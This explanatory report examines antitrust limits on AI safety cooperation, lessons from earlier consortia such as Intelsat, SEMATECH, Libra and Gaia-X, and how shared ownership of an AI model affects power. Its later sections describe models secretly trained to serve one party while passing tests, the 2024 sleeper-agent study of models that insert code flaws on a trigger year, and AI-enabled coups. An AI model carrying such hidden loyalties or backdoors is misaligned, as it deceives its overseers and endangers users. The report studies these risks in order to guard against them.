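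In the late 1960s and early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller and Hydrolevel sold competing devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. A McDonnell & Miller vice president who sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers helped draft a question to the society about time delays in such devices. The committee's chairman wrote a reply that made Hydrolevel's device look dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Under this rule, a consortium might be liable for damages if an engineer on loan from a robot maker used the consortium's name to discredit a competitor's robot.

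*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical cables in its electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes feared the competition, so they and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

The steel producers had followed the association's rules, and the largest of them argued that the vote was exempt from antitrust liability as a form of political lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in the result.

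A sincere belief that an agreement improves safety is not a complete defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

American courts have no single formula for telling a safety rule from an exclusion, but these cases suggest several checks:

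- Members can name the danger and show that the product causes it.
- The rule applies equally to the members' own products.
- The people who decide do not gain from keeping the product out.
- The excluded company can see the evidence, answer it and appeal.
- No milder rule would control the danger as well.

Suppose a consortium refuses its model to any maker whose robot arm doesn't stop at least 10 centimetres from a person. A startup loses access because its arm stops at 8 centimetres. This looks like a safety rule, but it would look like exclusion if a core member kept its access with an arm that stops at 6 centimetres, or if passing required a sensor that only the core member sells when a cheaper one would work as well.

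The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach to standards. Members usually face little risk if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. A binding safety threshold fails the third condition, so members may have to justify it, but this does not make it illegal.

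Companies can also break the law by agreeing to limit how far they improve a product. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met for years to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission accepted that they could cooperate on technical questions, but found that they had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. Consortium members should therefore treat a shared threshold as a minimum and leave each company free to make its own products safer.

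### The dispute over a waiver

These rules became an issue for the leading American developers in 2026, when they discussed slowing down. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, an idea Anthropic had raised. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

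OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said three days later that no waiver was needed. By then OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and the three were planning a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Lehane compared the companies' cooperation to airlines helping one another on safety.

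Lehane's argument is sound for exchanging warnings, but it does not cover an agreement to slow down. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output or innovation, and that existing laws, including the research Act, offer only partial protection. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave room for joint safety work.

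Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the whole plan. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he accused the leading labs of acting as a "cartel" and wanting to write the rules for everyone else. He agreed that AI needs safeguards, but wanted standards based on evidence and written by a wider group.

Gomez gave two precedents. In 1975 American regulators approved three credit-rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Those agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for manufacturers to give up control over who sold and serviced them.

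The car example is closer to a shared AI model, because the carmakers used safety to justify control over other businesses. The EU later required them to give independent repairers access to technical information. The rating agencies better show what can happen when a regulator approves a few insiders without publishing entry criteria. Cohere has a commercial reason to object because it competes with the labs it criticises, but any startup that a consortium turned away would have one too.

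Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, and built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Their evidence includes Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports.

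The consumers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Competitors can each decide independently to slow down, and even praise one another for it, without breaking the law. But the case shows that a company can create evidence against itself by announcing that it will act if its rivals do.

A consortium that delays its own model runs far less antitrust risk than separate developers that agree to delay theirs, because the consortium has one shared product and somebody has to decide when it is ready. The risk returns if members extend the delay to models they own separately. Noetra's board could postpone a release after a failed safety test, but it would run a serious risk of breaking competition law if it also asked Sakana AI to hold back a finished version of Sawara.

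### What the Justice Department has said since

In April, before the dispute, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, responded to the waiver request on 17 September by offering to meet any leading lab with a concern. He said none had asked. He was considering whether to update the government's antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The 2014 guidance lets competitors share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it.

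The same approach would suit reports of model flaws and accidents. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the approach might not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A consortium could therefore rely on it to tell a competitor how attackers defeat a safeguard, but not to ask when the competitor's next model will come out.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, was more hostile. He said people should be deeply suspicious of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

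Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Their request went well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had described.

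On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that says they will meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The accord might make federal officials reluctant to sue over those meetings, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, so customers and state governments can still sue.

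The Justice Department has since turned to enforcement more generally. In November it announced an AI task force, co-chaired by Woodward, that includes the antitrust division, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. On 3 December it published guidance on how prosecutors will judge a company's controls on AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance creates no new legal obligations. Smalley does not mention agreements between competitors.

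The department had probably not issued the antitrust guidance that Woodward mentioned, since experts were still calling for it in mid-November. Most respondents to a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the 1978 engineers' case to argue that agencies should not trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name its experts, so readers cannot check whom they work for.

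A consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter without waiting for general guidance. It describes its plan, and the letter states whether the department currently intends to challenge that plan. ProMarket recommended this for the companies that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and noted that joint ventures and information sharing are the most common subjects of these requests. In Japan, companies can consult the Fair Trade Commission before they start joint research. Neither the letter nor the consultation stops a customer or an excluded competitor from suing, so the members should also record the danger they found and why they chose their rule.

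## How control worked in earlier consortia

Companies and governments have shared control of expensive technology before. Intelsat ran a global satellite network, and SEMATECH did research for American chipmakers. Libra was meant to become a digital currency, and Gaia-X was meant to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies.

These cases are well documented partly because their members quarrelled or the projects failed. They can suggest how a dominant member gains or loses control, but not how often it happens.

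| | Intelsat | SEMATECH | Libra, later Diem | Gaia-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Comsat had 61%, later 40% at most | Each member had a board seat | Each member had one vote | Members, but only European firms could join the board |
| Who supplied the key resource | Comsat and NASA | Members and the US government | Facebook | Large cloud companies, many of them American |
| Who could join | Nearly any country | American chipmakers | Large firms and non-profits | Almost any organisation |
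| What members disputed | Comsat's power | Cost and direction | Whether to risk regulators' anger | Admitting American and Chinese firms |
| How control changed | Renegotiation, then privatisation | State funding ended and foreign firms joined | Payment firms left and regulators objected | A founder left |

### Intelsat: a majority owner that also ran the system

The US Congress created Comsat, a private company, in 1962 to build a satellite network with other countries. Telecommunications carriers owned half of its shares and the general public owned the rest, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

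In 1964 Comsat and representatives of 18 other countries founded Intelsat. Each member had a quota, a percentage that set its votes, ownership and share of the costs. Comsat had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Japan 2, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

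Comsat held 61 percent of the votes, so it could win an ordinary vote by itself, but it needed other members' support on 14 important matters, including budgets, prices, launches and large contracts. These required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5 percent. Britain and France together could give Comsat enough votes, but France and West Germany, with 12.2 percent between them, fell just short. Comsat could also veto any decision, because the other members together held only 39 percent.

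The European members held 30.5 percent. Comsat needed 12.5 points of support from other members to pass a proposal, so if the Europeans all voted against it, the 8.5 percent held by Canada, Australia and Japan was not enough. But if members had not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, Comsat needed only 8.5 points. On these matters, Europe could delay Comsat for two months but could not stop it if the other three countries all supported it.

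Nearly any country could join, because membership was open to all states in the International Telecommunication Union. The founders' quotas shrank to make room for newcomers, whose original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent. Forethought gives Comsat's original share as 60.1 percent, but the treaty's figure is 61.0. With 60.1 percent, Comsat could have fallen to 49.9 percent and lost its majority.

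Comsat also managed Intelsat, which gave it power beyond its votes. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most contractors and signed the contracts. Intelsat's governing committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, and Comsat had to give committee members the information they needed. Every member could use inventions from the joint work free of charge in the shared network. Members could also nominate engineers to help assess designs, but Comsat had to approve them.

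According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology. They also depended on American rockets. NASA launched the French-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 on the condition that it would not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition gave Europe a strong reason to develop its own rocket, Ariane.

### How Comsat lost control

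The founders had agreed to replace the 1964 terms with permanent ones. That promise helped the United States get a quick, favourable deal, but it also gave the other members a date to challenge Comsat.

American negotiators hoped to change little about how Intelsat was run. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US position paper, proposed keeping Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and creating a members' assembly with little power. The first American delegation leader thought a single conference would be enough. The talks, which began in 1969, took 27 months, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time, recalled that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" and that the other members wanted to make it international.

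Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the members settled the remaining disputes in May 1971. The new agreement changed Comsat's votes, its role as manager and the rules on rival networks, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

Each member's ownership share was now based on its use of the satellites. No governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. If Comsat had 50.6 percent and there were 19 other governors, each of the others would gain almost 0.6 of a percentage point, which would matter more to a governor with 1 percent than to one with 10.

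An important decision needed support from either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes those three had. Comsat had been able to block a decision alone under the 1964 agreement, but under these rules, on a board of 20, it needed at least three other governors to join it.

**Management.** Comsat kept the technical work under a contract that ended six years after the agreement took effect in February 1973. During the transition, Intelsat's secretary general could observe Comsat's main contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976, and would then be responsible for all management and supervise Comsat's work until the contract ended.

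**Rival networks.** The United States wanted a single global system, while Europe wanted the right to build its own. The compromise required members to consult Intelsat before using a rival international network. An assembly in which every country had one vote then judged whether the network would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but it could only make a recommendation.

A letter in the US State Department's historical records shows that these talks also affected other negotiations. Its writer wanted to protect Intelsat while securing European help with the American space programme after Apollo, and worried that the two sides interpreted the clause on rival networks differently. Europe's small share of the votes therefore did not reflect what it could offer the United States outside Intelsat.

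Washburn thought Comsat's managers accepted the terms because they saw they would lose control anyway. More countries were joining, and their traffic was growing faster than America's. Washburn was defending a deal he had helped make, but the ownership figures support his view. By July 2001 Comsat held only 21.8 percent, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

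In an ordinary company, a core member keeps the same stake even if others use the product more. If Sony's share of Noetra's users fell by half, its shareholding would stay the same unless Sony sold shares or Noetra issued new ones.

### From shared network to private company

Intelsat charged all its members the same price for the same service, but their customers could pay far more. European telephone companies bought circuits for less than $400 a month and sold them for more than $6,000, according to the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996). Part of the difference paid for ground stations and land lines. But most members were the only companies allowed to sell Intelsat's capacity in their own countries, so their customers could not switch to a cheaper seller.

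Intelsat's members owned and managed it and were its main customers, and many also controlled their national telephone networks. They therefore had several reasons to resist competitors. The OECD wrote that Intelsat could in principle block a rival network, although the 1971 agreement had made Intelsat's findings only advisory.

The United States, which had once insisted on a single system, began encouraging private competitors in the mid-1980s. One of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and that nobody could sue it. Intelsat's own leaders found that governments took too long to reach decisions together.

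In July 2001 Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred nearly all its assets to a private company in Bermuda. The former members received shares in proportion to their investments, and they and their successors still owned more than three-quarters of the company in May 2004. That August its board approved a sale to four private investors. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poorer countries and those that depended on its satellites.

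Intelsat was easier to govern than an AI consortium because a country that left had to pay its share of contracts already signed and could not take a copy of the satellites with it. A member that leaves an AI consortium with the weights can run the model the next day, and so can anyone who receives the file.

Satellites also improved slowly enough to allow long negotiations. The new agreement took effect four years after talks began. Noetra plans to release a model every year, so a dispute of that length would span four releases.

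Intelsat's harm test protected Intelsat from competitors. It did not cover harm to the public, though a failed satellite mostly cut off calls and broadcasts. The members agreed not to hold one another liable if a satellite broke down. An AI consortium could copy Intelsat's voting rules and still have no rule for stopping a dangerous release.

### SEMATECH: equal seats and unequal costs

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. They had about 80 percent of American chip sales and paid half of an annual budget of roughly $240 million, according to *DRAM Scam*, a 1992 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that opposed the project. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year.

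Each SEMATECH member had a seat on the board, but members did not contribute equally. IBM and AT&T supplied the chip production methods SEMATECH started with. In the mid-1990s it employed more than 800 people, about a quarter of them on assignment from members, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. Many of the others had worked for a member before. Noetra relies on seconded engineers in much the same way, but unlike SEMATECH, it has a core group of four owners.

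Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Small companies could therefore pay a larger share of their sales than the largest ones did. A company with chip sales of $50 million paid 2 percent, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 percent.

Companies that stayed out could also fall behind. SEMATECH paid equipment makers to develop new machines, and its members got early access to them. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, complained that this put non-members at a disadvantage even though taxpayers had paid half the cost. Rodgers had a commercial interest in complaining, but so would any workshop that had to wait for Noetra's model.

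SEMATECH's founders had planned to develop production methods together, but they were reluctant to show one another their best work, so the consortium put more of its money into the companies that supplied their equipment. Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman described this change in a 1994 study. The new direction was not what every member had joined for. LSI Logic and Micron Technology left in 1992, and Harris followed, partly because they were dissatisfied with the change. All three were much smaller chipmakers than Intel or Motorola.

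Eleven of SEMATECH's 14 founders stayed. This suggests that it didn't serve only its largest members, but a company may also stay because it fears losing early access to equipment.

### What SEMATECH did to research spending

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested two explanations of what members gained from SEMATECH. Members should have spent more on research if the consortium committed them to work they would otherwise have left to others, and less if it let them share work each had been doing separately. Only the first explanation would justify a subsidy, because companies already have a reason to share work that saves them money.

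Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used the published accounts of American semiconductor companies to compare members with non-members before and after 1987. They controlled for three things:

- lasting differences between companies, such as one that always spends heavily on research
- events in a particular year that affected the whole industry
- a company's age, since young companies often spend more of their income on research

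Suppose, for example, that members cut research spending from 12 to 11 percent of sales after joining, while similar non-members raised theirs from 12 to 13 percent. Membership would appear to have lowered research spending by 2 percent of sales, even though members' own spending fell by only 1 percent of sales.

*High Tech R&D Subsidies*, the working-paper version of Irwin and Klenow's study, estimates that SEMATECH led its members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total, which supports the sharing explanation. The government's $100 million did not make up for the cut. Even if the companies' accounts left out their payments to SEMATECH, also about $100 million, total research spending would still have been about $100 million lower.

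The members could have spent less and still learned as much. If five companies share the result of one experiment instead of each running it, they save money. But the estimate doesn't separate these savings from savings made by dropping research altogether.

The estimate is also uncertain. *SEMATECH Revisited*, published in 2003, describes the effect as small and of only marginal statistical significance, so chance could plausibly explain it. The comparison group was weak too, because nearly all the largest chipmakers were SEMATECH members. If something else made large companies cut research after 1987, those cuts could look like an effect of SEMATECH.

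A similar saving could reduce safety in an AI consortium. If five companies share one test of a model instead of each running their own, they will all miss any danger that test misses, even one that separate tests might have found. The study did not examine this, since SEMATECH had no comparable product to test.

Control of SEMATECH changed without a fight over votes. Its board decided in 1994 to stop asking for federal money after 1996, and foreign chipmakers joined in the late 1990s. A consortium can give up government funding only if its members can pay for the work themselves. That would be much harder for Noetra, because the state is paying for most of the research and expects to own the results.

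Chips and AI models both improve quickly, so early access is valuable in both cases. But SEMATECH mainly produced know-how and better machines, which a competitor could use only with skilled staff and a factory costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a stolen AI model requires only suitable computers.

### Libra: one vote, but most of the engineers

Facebook announced Libra in June 2019 as a digital currency that people could send through its messaging apps. An association in Geneva would govern it. Facebook's subsidiary Calibra was one of 28 founding members, along with Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber and several charities.

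The Libra Association's rules were meant to stop any member from dominating. Companies had to invest at least $10 million, and more money could buy more votes. But no member could cast more than one vote or 1 percent of the total, whichever was greater. With fewer than 100 members, that meant one vote each. Facebook promised to give up its leading role once the currency launched.

Until then, Facebook had far more influence than its one vote gave it. Its engineers had designed the system and written most of the early code, and its apps could offer Libra to more than two billion people. The other members could outvote Facebook but could not replace those users. Comsat's partners could not replace it before 1971 either, but Comsat's votes matched its importance.

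Regulators treated Libra as Facebook's project. They worried that a currency used by so many people could weaken national monetary policy, help money launderers or cause a financial panic. On 8 October 2019, US senators Sherrod Brown and Brian Schatz wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that companies that joined the project could expect closer scrutiny of all their payment business, not just their work on Libra.

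PayPal had left four days before the letter. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay and Mercado Pago left on 11 October, and the travel company Booking Holdings soon followed. The founders could leave easily because they had signed only non-binding agreements, as *The New York Times* had reported in June. The timing suggests that pressure from politicians mattered, but the companies may also have doubted that Libra would make money.

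The remaining 21 members signed the association's charter on 14 October and elected a board of five, with one seat for Facebook's subsidiary. Facebook's share of the votes had risen from 3.6 to 4.8 percent because there were fewer members. Its real influence probably rose by more, since the association had lost the companies that knew most about running a global payment network.

Later that month Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that Facebook would have to leave if the association launched the currency without approval from American regulators. This was a promise to obey regulators, but it also showed that the voting limit mattered little, because even if twenty members voted to launch, Facebook could make the launch almost worthless by leaving.

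The association tried to satisfy its critics in 2020 by shifting its plans towards coins tied to single national currencies, hiring a former US Treasury official as chief executive and changing its name to Diem. Diem still had no approval in October 2021, so Facebook, the core member, began a trial of its digital wallet with another company's currency while the other members waited.

Diem sold its technology to Silvergate Bank in January 2022 for about $182 million and closed down. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

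Libra resembles an AI model more closely than a satellite does. It was software that anyone could copy, and it could have harmed people who never used it. Outsiders were able to stop it partly because a payment system needs licences and the cooperation of banks. A consortium can often release an AI model without either, so regulators may have less time to object.

Diem's code remained in circulation after the project closed. Former Facebook engineers founded two companies, Aptos and Mysten Labs, that built new networks on Diem's ideas and software. Facebook's user base had been the main reason for concern about Diem, and the new networks did not have it. A copy of a dangerous AI model, however, could be enough on its own to cause harm.

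### Gaia-X: admitting the companies it was meant to balance

Germany's economy ministry presented Gaia-X in 2019 as a way for Europeans to store and share data under European rules. France joined, and 22 companies and research organisations from the two countries founded an association in Brussels to run it. Gaia-X writes standards and does not own a cloud service, so it is not a consortium in the sense used here. But its members had to decide whether to admit the companies that already dominated the market, and any consortium may face the same decision.

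In November 2020 the association said that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba would be among its members. Only organisations headquartered in Europe could sit on the board, but the foreign companies could send experts to the working groups that drafted the technical rules.

There was a practical case for admitting American companies. They ran most of Europe's cloud computing, so a standard they ignored would have covered only a small part of the market. But they had little reason to help write rules that would make it easy for customers to leave them. They could also afford to send more experts to meetings than a small European provider could.

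Scaleway, a French cloud company and a founding member of Gaia-X, announced in November 2021 that it would not renew its membership. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, argued that the large foreign companies were distracting and slowing the association, which preserved their lead. The announcement came during the annual Gaia-X summit, which some of those companies sponsored.

Lechelle ran a competitor of Amazon and Microsoft and would have gained from rules that kept them out. OVHcloud, a larger French provider, stayed in the project. Disagreement among members may also explain the slow progress. Politico reported in October 2021 that they were quarrelling over the project's aims, and French and German companies could have disagreed about those even without the American companies.

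That November the association published plans for labels showing how well a service protects data, and it reserved the highest level for providers based in Europe. This suggests that keeping the board European had some effect. But a label does not make customers switch, and the American companies kept most of the market.

The association lost a founder when Scaleway left, but the remaining members still had products because each ran its own services. Members of an AI consortium, by contrast, may all depend on one model. A dominant cloud company that joined could have more power than Amazon had in Gaia-X, even if it were kept off the board, because it might run the computers that store the consortium's weights.

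## Whether shared ownership spreads power or concentrates it

A company with 44 owners seems hard to use for seizing power, because its chief executive cannot defy the largest shareholders for long and engineers from competing firms see what it is building. But it also brings together firms that might otherwise have competed, and a few of them may make all the decisions.

OpenAI shows how much power the head of a single developer can have. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Noetra's chief executive would find it harder to regain his job this way, because many of his engineers are on loan from other companies and have jobs to return to.

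Loaned engineers also make secrets harder to keep. If someone altered Noetra's model to favour SoftBank and a Sony engineer noticed, Sony would want to know. And a core member with 15 percent of the votes can't pass an ordinary resolution alone.

These checks work only if the owners want different things, and they may all want to keep a competitor out. Suppose a robot startup offers the invented consortium 200 million yen a year for a licence, but its competition would cost the four core members, which all make robots, 1 billion yen a year in profit. The four would receive only 60 percent of the fee, or 120 million yen, so they refuse. A bank that owns 1 percent would rather accept, since it would get part of the fee and lose nothing, but the four can outvote it. The public would then see the refusal as the decision of all 44 companies, even though only four made it.

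### One rival fewer or one more

The market for advanced models may end up with few developers even without consortia. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that economies of scale and scope favor concentration. Training a model is expensive, but a developer can then adapt it cheaply to many uses, from planning holidays to finding errors in code, and so spread the cost more widely than a small company can.

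More than one developer can survive if customers will pay enough to cover each one's training costs. Suppose training a model costs 300 billion yen and customers will pay 500 billion in total. One developer would make a profit, but two that split the market equally would each lose 50 billion. If customers will pay 700 billion, both can survive. A consortium could therefore remove a viable competitor in the larger market, but not in the smaller one.

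NEDO put Noetra in the first group when it argued that no Japanese company could easily pay for enough GPUs alone. But Mynavi News' *国産マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発へ ソフトバンクやソニーなど44社がNoetraに出資* (2026) lists Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, Fujitsu and Rakuten among Noetra's investors. All four have developed language models, as have NEC and a SoftBank subsidiary. NEC's chief executive said in the launch announcement that NEC is one of the few Japanese companies that can build a model from scratch and run it for customers.

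He also argued that a jointly built Japanese model would give the country more choice. That is true for customers choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, but would be less true for those choosing among Japanese suppliers if the six developers gave up their own models. There is little sign of that so far, since Sakana AI, Preferred Networks and SoftBank's subsidiary are all still developing their own.

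### One Western project or several

Researchers have debated a much larger merger, in which Western countries would combine all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any economically useful task as well as the most capable people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that such a merger would probably do more harm than good.

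The main attraction of a single Western project is that it would end racing between Western developers, who may neglect safety if they fear losing to a competitor. But the gain might be small, because teams inside the project could still race each other and China might speed up in response. Competition can also improve safety, because developers examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible.

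The effect on security is unclear too. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it attracts more determined thieves. A consortium that built one very valuable model and gave copies to dozens of members could attract those thieves and also have many systems to defend.

Forethought's answer depends on how a single project would affect the distribution of power. Such a project would have no competitors with the skill to expose its misconduct, and none to serve the people it turned away. Its founders could write rules to share access and limit its authority, but its leaders could later drop them. A developer with competitors can't stop selling its best model so easily, because it would lose customers to them.

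How much concentration of power people will accept depends largely on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Researchers at Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thinks the risk is far higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

The more a consortium's members could have built separately, the more the argument applies to it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged their projects, most of the competition at the frontier would disappear. A merger of six Japanese developers far behind them would hardly affect that competition.

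Forethought also suggests a safer design for a single project. The project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. NEDO's plan to give other Japanese companies the weights is similar. If NEDO keeps to it, Noetra will concentrate power less than a consortium that sells finished products itself.

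### How a few people could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describe an extreme case in which a small group, such as the leaders of an AI project or a government, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. No current consortium has a model capable of this, but the paper's three mechanisms are a useful test of what extra owners can prevent.

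A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 38,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 59 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so the figure for 100 people is too low, but the difference would still be large.

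While people do most of Noetra's work, drawing them from many companies helps spread power. If AI later does most of the research, an owner that lends engineers will lose much of its ability to stop a project unless it also runs some of the computers or holds a key needed to unlock the weights.

Developers could train a model to secretly serve one person or company while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can last. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, though it was much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

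Having more owners helps expose a model's hidden loyalties if those owners can examine the weights and the training records, since competitors have a good reason to look for a loyalty to somebody else. But a steelmaker with 1 percent of the shares probably has neither the specialists nor the access, and every company that lends engineers adds people who could plant a hidden loyalty. One planted for commercial gain might make the model work slightly better on one member's robots. The other members could measure the difference on their own machines, but they would struggle to prove that anyone intended it.

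Whoever controls the most capable model could use it to plan, hack or design weapons before others could defend themselves. If AI also sped up AI research, their lead might grow. Having 44 owners limits this risk if they all receive each version on the same day, but not if a few core members secretly use a stronger version internally. A separate developer with a model as good as the secret one would protect the public better than a 45th shareholder, because the core members would then have little advantage.

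### An Intelsat for AGI

In March 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed early Intelsat, which combined an American majority with allied checks, as a model for an international AGI project. They argued that Intelsat was a useful design if governments wanted such a project, but did not argue that the project was desirable.

They also listed ways in which AGI differs from satellites. It has more important military uses, so the United States might be less willing to share it. But the United States depends more on its allies than it did in the 1960s. It needs advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and chipmakers need machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Allies could use this dependence to bargain for better terms, though the talks might then take longer.

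Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) goes further and tentatively supports such a project. The organisation's 2024 analysis, which it seems to contradict, addressed the different question of whether the West should merge its projects at all. The newer note compares an international project with a project run by the American government alone, regulated private companies, and a project led by the United Nations. It argues that a temporary monopoly would give developers time to slow down, provided that no single country controlled it.

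The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be set aside for countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including releasing weights and deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

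The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check on the United States than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote them. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would still need five other founders to agree, so the allies have a secure say only because the project counts countries as well as shares.

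The proposal is also designed to prevent the United States from taking the model. Half the computing would be outside American territory, and every founder's leaders would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would make exclusive access much harder. But the weights normally have to be decrypted for the model to run, so whoever operates it could obtain a full copy unless the hardware prevents that. The note proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible.

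A reader who commented on Forethought's earlier proposal doubted that a multinational project could stop the technology from spreading at all. Having more founders makes it harder for any one of them to seize the model, but it also creates more places from which the model could be stolen.

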